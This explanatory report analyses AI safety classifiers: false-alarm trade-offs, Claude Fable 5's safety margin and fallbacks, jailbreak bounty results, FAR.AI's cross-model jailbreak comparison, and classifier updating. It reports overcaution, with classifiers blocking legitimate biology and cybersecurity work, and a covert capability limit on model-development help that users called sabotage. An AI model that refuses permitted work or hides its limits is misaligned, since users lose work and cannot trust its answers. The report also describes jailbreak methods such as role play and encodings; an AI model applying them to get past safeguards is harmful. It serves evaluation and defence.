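If a miss is 8,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being harmful. That threshold would be absurd for spam but is defensible for biological weapons. Google's researchers made a similar choice. They gave the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, but with 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, as in this example, their weighting still makes one missed attack 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

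### From 44% to 0.05%

Anthropic's published refusal figures from early 2025 and the end of that year measure different things, so the steep drop between them doesn't necessarily mean that false alarms fell steeply.

| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | 44% | Share of ordinary Claude.ai traffic refused, with classifiers for all CBRN weapons |
| Its successor, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Refusals added to the model's own, with classifiers for chemical weapons only |
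| Older design as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Share of production queries refused, with classifiers for all CBRN weapons |
| Production system, December 2025 | 0.05% | Share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries flagged in a shadow deployment |

The fall from 44% to 0.38 percentage points reflects a narrower subject as well as better training and new thresholds. The 0.38 figure is imprecise because the sample was small. A true rate of 0.05% would produce only two or three refusals in 5,000 conversations.

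Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a reduction of almost 90%. The reduction is about a third when compared with the 0.073% for their own version of the older design. The second comparison is probably fairer, because they measured both rates themselves on production queries.

Red teamers also found serious jailbreaks in the production system at about a quarter of the older design's rate. The drop in both refusals and jailbreaks suggests a better classifier and not just a looser threshold, although the newer rate is based on only one jailbreak. The production system still refused slightly more than two others the researchers built, the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the earlier cascade (0.036%).

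### A wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations. A more capable model raises M in the formula, because an attacker gains more from its help.

Anthropic responded with what it calls a safety margin, meaning that the classifiers block some probably harmless requests on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

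In an invented example, a developer would normally block anything that scores above 0.5 but lowers the threshold to 0.2 to create a margin. A harmful request scores 0.8, and an attacker's disguise reduces this to 0.4. The disguised request would have passed the normal threshold, but the lower one still blocks it. A weak jailbreak may therefore unblock only requests that originally score inside the margin, between 0.2 and 0.5, which are unlikely to be dangerous. However, the lower threshold also blocks a harmless question that scores 0.3.

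Anthropic also reduced F, the harm from a false alarm, by replacing most refusals with a fallback. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. An attacker whose request goes to Opus 4.8 can still get whatever help that model would give, but it has its own safeguards.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor).

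A fallback has drawbacks beyond a weaker answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the flagged text may then trigger another fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Developers who reach Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops without an answer from another model.

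### Complaints about the launch

The classifiers initially blocked almost all biology. The news report *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) described Fable 5 switching to the weaker model for basic questions about cancer. The trade publication pharmaphorum reported in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* that rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity had caused a backlash from AI researchers. The AI newsletter Interconnects called the biology and cybersecurity filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but considered them consistent with Anthropic's stated views.

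Anthropic did not dispute that it was blocking legitimate work. In Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, one of the company's heads of product, said it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer fallbacks on harmless requests over time. Anthropic later argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. This defence is reasonable for the many users who rarely ask about biology, but much weaker for biologists, who got little of the new model's ability in their own field either way.

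Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, without telling the affected users. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Sharon Goldman of Fortune reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" for this.

In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard partly to limit false alarms. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. But a user who doesn't know about a false alarm cannot report it, rephrase the request or discount the answer. Anthropic called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

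Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July after a suspension prompted by US export controls. The restored model had a new cybersecurity classifier, which for a time flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

### The August rewrite of the biology rules

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work.

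Anthropic's explanation is that the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones, and that the boundary moved so that fewer harmless requests fell inside the safety margin. The company doesn't report how much each change contributed.

The model remained largely unavailable for professional research. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. These subjects are difficult because useful research can involve dangerous material. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Attackers can also present dangerous work as ordinary research, so even a classifier that understands a request perfectly may not be able to identify its purpose.

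### Four categories of cybersecurity use

Cybersecurity has the same problem, because defenders often use attackers' methods to test their own systems. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
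| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the safety margin may cause some false positives |

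The prohibited category includes some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade detection. Anthropic blocks these because they help attackers much more than they help defenders.

The rule about finding vulnerabilities is unusual because it depends on what other models can do. Anthropic considers it useful for Fable to find and fix a flaw that several widely available models can also find, but if only Fable can find it, a jailbreak would give attackers a new capability. The boundary has to move as other companies' models improve, even if Fable stays the same.

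Anthropic relaxed this rule for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, allowing all users to search for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still redirect searches of compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source code. They also redirect requests to create exploits and requests for penetration testing (authorised break-in tests).

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using the company's coding tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction comes from the new rule, which permits requests to find flaws in source code. Those requests are no longer blocked, but that doesn't show that the classifier applies the rules more accurately.

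The safety margin also remained wide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company widened it because the model was better at cyberattacks. The model's safeguards caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research. The two tests contain different tasks, so the smaller gap does not prove that the safeguards became less disruptive.

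### Whether more harmful requests get through

Anthropic hasn't published the share of harmful biology requests its classifier caught before and after the August update, which is the figure that matters most. It reports that the updated classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but the 85% reduction could have come with anything from no loss of protection to a substantial one. A useful test would run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and report how many each missed.

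It is also unclear what fell by 85%. In August Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is right, people asking advanced questions may have seen a smaller improvement.

The evidence is better for cybersecurity. The system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test, while blocking significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did. This suggests that Anthropic reduced false alarms without missing more of the plainly harmful requests. But the coverage test can't show whether disguised requests now get through more often. Anthropic tests that separately.

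The test of vulnerability finding may also have a blind spot. Anthropic drew its examples from traffic that its own monitoring probes had selected, and a language model graded them. If a probe and the classifier tend to miss the same unusual requests, the test would leave those requests out.

The figures for false alarms are also incomplete. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on a personal blog, points out that "under 5% of sessions" can mean very different things to different users, because a session may be one question in a chat window or an agent's run of several hundred steps. If each step had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a one-step session would almost never fall back, but a 500-step session would do so about 5% of the time. An average over all sessions doesn't show how often long runs fall back, even though interrupting them may do more harm.

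Anthropic's billing rules are a small clue that its false-positive rate is higher for cybersecurity than for biology, distillation or model development. As of September 2026, the company charged for requests in those last three categories that it blocked before the model had replied, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It explained that the categories it charged for had the lowest false-positive rates.

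### Looser safeguards for verified professionals

A classifier usually can't tell from a request alone whether a penetration tester has the owner's permission. An access programme can check this before the conversation starts and then give approved users looser safeguards. In the formula, vetting lowers p for everyone admitted. F is higher for these users, since a false alarm may stop work they do every day. Both differences justify blocking less, even though the model and the possible harm are the same.

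Anthropic runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program first offered security teams reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, and they can now also apply for access to Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government for Mythos 5.1, relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place.

OpenAI similarly runs a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Axios reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

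Vetting moves some errors from the classifier to the admissions process. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory may have a legitimate need but no institution to vouch for them. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic offered it only to certain US organisations. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account could also exploit the looser safeguards, so access programmes still need monitoring. By default, Anthropic requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for this purpose.

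Another way round the trade-off is to give people the model's results without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this approach for a tool called Claude Security. The customer chooses the code to scan, Mythos 5 searches it for vulnerabilities, and the tool returns findings with suggested fixes, each of which a person must approve. The customer can't ask Mythos to turn a finding into an attack, so the system depends less on guessing the customer's intentions, although someone could still misuse the findings. The approach works best when a developer can specify the useful output in advance, as with a software patch. It would be harder to apply to open-ended biology research, where scientists often can't choose the next question until they've seen the last answer.

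## Attack success from one model generation to the next

Developers seldom test successive generations of models with the same attacks and grading. In most comparisons, the attackers, the questions or the grading threshold changed along with the safeguards. Anthropic has come closest to a consistent series. It tested four classifier systems in similar bounty programmes and reported how many serious jailbreaks participants found per thousand queries.

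### Four Anthropic systems

Participants in each programme looked for a single strategy that would get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The pass mark was half the helpful-only score. The table gives the number of serious jailbreaks that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported for each system, where a serious jailbreak answered more than five of the eight questions. The 95% intervals show which true rates are compatible with each count, assuming jailbreaks are rare, independent events (a Poisson model).

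| System | Guarded model | Serious jailbreaks | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | None |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | None |

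The rate fell by 73% from the first system to the production system, but the production rate depends on a single jailbreak and the intervals for the two rates overlap widely. If the production system had been no better than the first, its 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck.

The production system's lower jailbreak rate could be due to luck. It received 22% of the 893,000 queries that participants sent to the two systems, so if both were equally robust, each of the 14 jailbreaks had a 22% chance of being against it. The chance that it would account for one or none of them is about 0.15, well above the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually use to rule out luck. If the production system had received twice as many queries and been jailbroken at the same rate, with two jailbreaks in 396,000 queries, the probability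 would have fallen to about 0.05.

There is slightly better evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helped. All three newer systems do this, and together they had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries. The same calculation against the older pair gives about 0.045. The grouping is natural, but a grouping chosen after seeing the results is likely to make the figure look somewhat better than it is.

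The results show no real sign of progress among the three newer systems. The cascade and the production system were tested in the same version of the programme, and even if they were equally robust, the production system would have had at most one jailbreak about half the time. Anthropic introduced the cascade and the probe largely to save computation, so the lack of clear progress isn't a failure.

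Other things changed between the programmes too. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. That should have made jailbreaks easier to find. But Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so someone with answers to six of the eight had less reason to submit them. The guarded models also differed, though that probably mattered less.

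A query is also an uneven measure of effort. Participants averaged about 114 queries an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, so scripts probably sent many of them. Ten thousand small variations on a prompt that doesn't work would lower the discovery rate, even though the system would be no safer.

The time participants needed shows no clearer trend. By their own estimates, the four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions against the older pair took 27 hours each on average, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. But serious jailbreaks of the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the one against the production system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest jailbreak of the production system took longer than the quickest for any other system. That minimum comes from only one jailbreak, however, and a fast one is more likely to occur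 among thirteen.

### Expert time in the UK institute's tests

A bounty programme may find no universal jailbreak even when one exists. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

AISI measures progress by how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. For biological misuse, that time rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. This is probably the best evidence of improvement from outside the companies, because one organisation tested both models and the difference is too large to attribute to luck.

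The fortyfold figure comes from only one pair of models and one kind of misuse. It understates the improvement if AISI's team became more skilled in those six months, and overstates it if the team knew less about the second system than about the first. Progress in biology also may not carry over to other subjects. In cybersecurity, AISI often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6.

A few hours of expert work is a serious obstacle to a novice, but not to an organised group that can hire an expert. The increase therefore matters most for the attackers with the fewest resources.

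### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, focused on cyberattacks and used a different definition of success. A universal jailbreak was now any prompt, script or piece of software that let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. This is harder to achieve than getting answers to six of eight questions, so finding no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 is a weaker assurance than finding no serious jailbreak would have been for the earlier systems.

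An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak by this definition in over 1,000 hours, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Outside organisations also found none on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic put total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government, AISI, private companies and its own staff.

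The bounty result alone can't show that Fable 5 was harder to break than a system from sixteen months earlier, because 1,000 hours is a short search. Participants in the public challenge of February 2025 found one clear universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour search would find none about three times in four. The comparison is rough because the two programmes covered different subjects. AISI's partial success in a short time suggests the same gap between bounty participants and specialists that appeared with the cascade.

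Anthropic also compared model generations by giving an automated red teamer up to 400 turns to get each model to complete a short cyberattack task. The red teamer could rewind or start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Anthropic's earlier generally available models. Most of the tasks were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks, which implies that some attacks succeeded on the simple ones. One of the older models, Claude Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that block cyberattack requests, so comparing Fable 5 with it shows the benefit of having such safeguards rather than of improving them.

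In another test, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks with its classifiers on, but the security news site The Hacker News noted that nobody tried to evade the safeguards. In a test that did include jailbreaks, an outside partner sent single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, some combined with one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none. That is a good result against attacks a casual user could copy from the internet, but the test covered only single prompts, and developers are most likely to have trained against publicly known techniques.

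### The disputed claims of June 2026

Within days of Fable 5's launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny claimed to have prompted the model using several cooperating AI agents, and that the screenshots covered cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also published the model's purported system prompt.

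Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, which in its view would require getting past the core safeguards and giving meaningful help with a high-risk activity. The company added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information that was already public, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. By contrast, Schneier on Security, the blog of security expert Bruce Schneier, treats the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

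The two sides were partly arguing about different things. In the ordinary sense, a jailbreak is anything that gets the model to say something its safeguards normally block. Fable 5 had an unusually wide safety margin, so much of what it normally blocked was harmless. Anthropic later wrote that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor ones that got responses within the safety margin, or sometimes to ambiguous requests, but not the behaviour that the classifiers exist to stop. It had expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and had never claimed that there would be none.

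Screenshots are poor evidence for either side. They show a few successes, but not the number of attempts or whether the same strategy would work on other requests. They also may not show which model replied, because the fallback can continue a conversation that starts with Fable 5 on the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, so an answer about psychological manipulation would not have had to get past any of them. To settle the matter, an independent evaluator would need the full prompts and a record of which model replied, and would have to grade each reply against a rubric.

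The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch and the improved ones that followed a separate report by Amazon. Anthropic, which built the system, says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgement covers the system as a whole and doesn't show whether Pliny's examples were genuine.

### Known attacks on three Claude models

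0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, made a more useful comparison by trying attacks from its catalogue on three releases. It found 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 (30% fewer) and 11 on Fable 5 (88% fewer than on Opus 4.8).

The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. But even if 0DIN had tried only a quarter of the attacks, and the rest had succeeded at the same rate, the total would have been 44, about half the figure for Opus 4.8.

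A catalogue of known attacks favours newer models, because their developers have had longer to learn about those attacks. The drop to 11 therefore reflects both safeguards that are better in general and safeguards that recognise these particular attacks. It's unclear from the counts how much each contributed, or how well the newer safeguards would stop a new attack.

Another June 2026 study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with software-generated attacks. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts, using four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three grading models then voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concludes that more got through than overall averages suggest. The ten categories cover a much wider area than Fable 5's classifiers do, so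 some of the successful attacks may have had to overcome only the model's refusal training.

### FAR.AI's comparison of July 2026

Comparisons between companies are harder to find than comparisons between one company's models. In the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested the leading models of four companies with the same attacks and graders.

The attacks combine building blocks from a set of 67, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a role-play scenario or a document to complete. The others add something to a core strategy, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up question. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possibilities. An experienced red teamer assembled another 500,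 choosing additions that tend to work.

Each combination then had to pass three rounds in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. It had to succeed on half of 8 requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
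|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each domain |

The difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is far too large to be luck or grading error. Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert-guided attacks did best on the same combinations of model and domain as the random attacks, so the red teamer seems to have exploited the same weak spots more efficiently rather than found new ones.

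Costs for Grok 4.5 ranged from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cybersecurity, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $307 in chemistry to $581 in cybersecurity. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model. Changing the assumptions behind the estimates changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

The tests also show that newer models are not always safer. In biology, the expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 overall. A likely explanation is that xAI, which develops Grok, improved its safeguards for biology and did little about the other domains. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since Grok 4.5 could write replies of up to 30,000 tokens and Grok 4.3 only about 8,000,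 but the shorter limit may have cut off fewer than one reply in a thousand.

FAR.AI's results don't show whether the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the table resist jailbreaks better than their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the older models either. 0DIN did find 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, but FAR.AI used a much stricter standard for what counted as a jailbreak.

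### The 75% cut-off

FAR.AI chose a high cut-off partly because experts disagreed about whether some of its chemistry and explosives questions were clearly harmful. A jailbreak that has to succeed on 54 of 72 requests can't qualify on a few doubtful ones. The early rounds reject few good candidates; a jailbreak that works 75% of the time would pass the first one about 97% of the time.

The drawback of this choice is that a jailbreak that works on half of all biology questions is not counted at all. An attacker who needs ten particular answers might still find it very useful, especially together with a second jailbreak that works on the other half.

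The grader's mistakes make the cut-off even harder to reach. In the check against human judgement, it missed 33% of the real successes in biology. If it missed successes at random at that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would be recorded as working on about 48, six short of the cut-off. The real effect is probably smaller, because the grader presumably misses fewer of the fully detailed answers that the best jailbreaks produce. The 33% is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 successes. Grok 4.3's ten universal jailbreaks in biology show that an attack could pass. Still, finding none for the newer models in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed only 11% of successes.

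The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, but the ranking still holds because the same grader scored every model.

### What zero in 1,000 can rule out

When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks therefore puts their frequency below about 0.3%. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so it could still contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks, although many would be near-copies of one another.

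The result is weaker for any single core strategy. FAR.AI spread its random attacks evenly over the 23 strategies, about 43 each. Finding no dangerous combinations in 43 attacks rules out only a frequency above about 7%. If one strategy were dangerous in one combination out of fifty, the random search would miss it about 42% of the time. The 500 expert-guided attacks make a miss less likely, but one person chose them, so they are not a random sample and the same formula doesn't apply.

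The $14,200 is also only a lower bound, set by the size of FAR.AI's search. It is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in biology because FAR.AI ran a search of the same size in each case and found nothing. The real cost could be slightly higher or a thousand times higher, so the figure can't show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

More importantly, FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop working. Its 1,500 fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, including cybersecurity, while AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. These results don't contradict each other, because AISI had inside information and OpenAI may have blocked those jailbreaks before FAR.AI ran its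 test. But a skilled team may need only an afternoon to jailbreak a model that has withstood a large test of fixed attacks.

The test also consisted of ordinary chat requests, with at most a few scripted follow-ups. It did not cover a model acting as an agent to carry out many steps of a cyberattack, the use that most worried Anthropic when it released Fable 5.

FAR.AI's count measures how often attacks get through, but the damage also depends on how good the answers are. Heavily disguising a request used to make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of ability disappears as models become more capable. A universal jailbreak of a 2026 model would then be more useful to an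 attacker than one of a 2025 model, because the newer model knows more and loses less of its ability when jailbroken. The overall risk may therefore rise even if the success rate falls.

### Models released since July

The evidence for later releases is less comparable. In its system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is yet another standard. Over the summer, Anthropic had pointed out that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and had proposed its own scale. The scale takes account of how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it.

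Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. If "critical" refers to that class, a universal jailbreak that its finder kept private might not qualify. The statement is good news about harm so far, but it can't be compared with the bounty results for earlier models to show a trend.

Fable 5.1's wider safety margin should by itself make attacks less likely to succeed. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split between a public and a restricted version.

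SecureBio compared two generations of OpenAI's newer models and found that GPT-6 Astra refused more dangerous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't measure attack success, because a model can refuse dangerous requests and still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. FAR.AI found that nearly all the models it tested, including Grok, refused nearly all of its requests when it asked plainly.

Google has also moved on to Gemini 4 since FAR.AI's test. The 231 universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro are not definite evidence of how its successor would perform, as the uneven change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 shows.

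### Classifiers or refusal training

For a guarded model, the attack success rate is the product of two shares:

ASR = r × c,

where r is the share of attacks that would get a harmful answer with the classifiers off, and c is the share of those answers that the classifiers miss. Suppose that an older model has r = 0.8 and c = 0.05, for an ASR of 4%, and a newer one has an ASR of 1%. Perhaps the classifiers now miss a quarter as many attacks and refusal training is no better. Perhaps each defence has halved its failures. Someone who sees only the 4% and the 1% can't tell.

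Anthropic's 2025 tests measured the model's own refusals and the classifiers separately, and the classifiers stopped most of the attacks. In the automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded without classifiers, and adding them cut that rate by about 95%. But those tests compared versions of one system. To find out how much of the improvement between generations came from the model and how much from the classifiers, a developer would have to run the same attacks on an old model and a new one, each with its classifiers on and off.

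Nearly all the results from 2026 are for complete systems. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close to a controlled comparison, since they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks that Mythos-class models are good at, so its safeguards must be the reason. This shows that the classifiers cover the right requests, but the tests included no attempt at evasion, so they don't show how much protection the classifiers add against an attacker.

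The models themselves have probably improved too. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off and found a large gain from an early version to an updated one. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason longer before answering, partly because they are more likely to notice that a request is a trick. As developers give models more time to reason, r may fall without any change to the classifiers.

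Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best systems to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI put a layered system around its ChatGPT Agent that July. These two companies started early, and they are the only ones in whose systems FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the classifiers rather than to other things the companies did in that time.

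Having classifiers is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. Google runs activation probes in Gemini, yet nearly half of the expert-guided attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal. xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons in its 2025 model card for Grok 4, but a year later chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok 4.5.

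## How classifiers are updated after new jailbreaks are found

A classifier that nobody updates becomes easier to beat. Attackers learn from each blocked prompt which wording to avoid, and a visible fallback notice confirms that a classifier stopped the prompt. Methods that work also spread, and most of the building blocks that Timm and colleagues used against Grok 4.5 came from public material.

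A harmful answer that gets past the classifiers is more useful to an attacker if it comes from a more capable model, so a miss rate that was tolerable for one model may be too high for the next. Developers also extend classifiers to new kinds of harm. Anthropic's first practical version covered only chemical weapons, while the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 also covered biology, cyberattacks and distillation. Each addition needs its own rules, training examples and tests.

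Probes need replacing most often because their weights fit only one model's activations. In a new model, an activation in the same position may encode something unrelated, and the number of activations may differ. The developer has to run the training exchanges through the new model, record its activations and fit the weights again. Fitting takes little compute, but the developer also has to check any thresholds that depend on the probe's scores. A text classifier can be moved from one model to the next without retraining because its input is text.

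### From a report to a release

Suppose a red teamer discovers a new kind of role play that gets restricted chemistry past a classifier. The developer may learn of it from a participant in its bounty programme, from an outside researcher, or through its own monitoring, in which slower checks look through past conversations for harmful replies that the classifiers missed. Staff then reproduce the jailbreak and judge its severity by how many questions it works on and whether the answers would give an attacker anything new.

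Next, the developer uses a language model to write many variants of the reported prompt, with other characters, settings and harmful requests. A classifier trained on just the one prompt might learn to recognise only that wording. The training set also needs harmless role play, including some about chemistry, or the classifier may start to treat role play itself as a warning sign.

Whether the constitution has to change depends on why the classifier failed. If the rules already restrict this chemistry and the classifier didn't recognise it inside a story, new examples may be enough. If the rules didn't cover the content or permitted it, the developer has to rewrite them and generate new training data. Developers can also use this process to make a classifier less strict, as Anthropic did in its August update to its biology rules.

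After retraining, the developer tests the classifier on the reported jailbreak and on variants left out of the training set. The developer should also rerun older attacks, since training on new examples can make a classifier worse at catching attacks it used to catch. Tests on ordinary conversations, especially those of specialists, show how many new false alarms the update causes. A shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic ran in December 2025, can measure these false alarms on live traffic before the new classifier starts blocking anything.

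Updating a classifier takes time, and the jailbreak still works until the update is deployed. In the meantime, a developer can lower the classifier's blocking threshold or suspend accounts, though these measures also affect some innocent users. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

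### Getting a jailbreak to the developer

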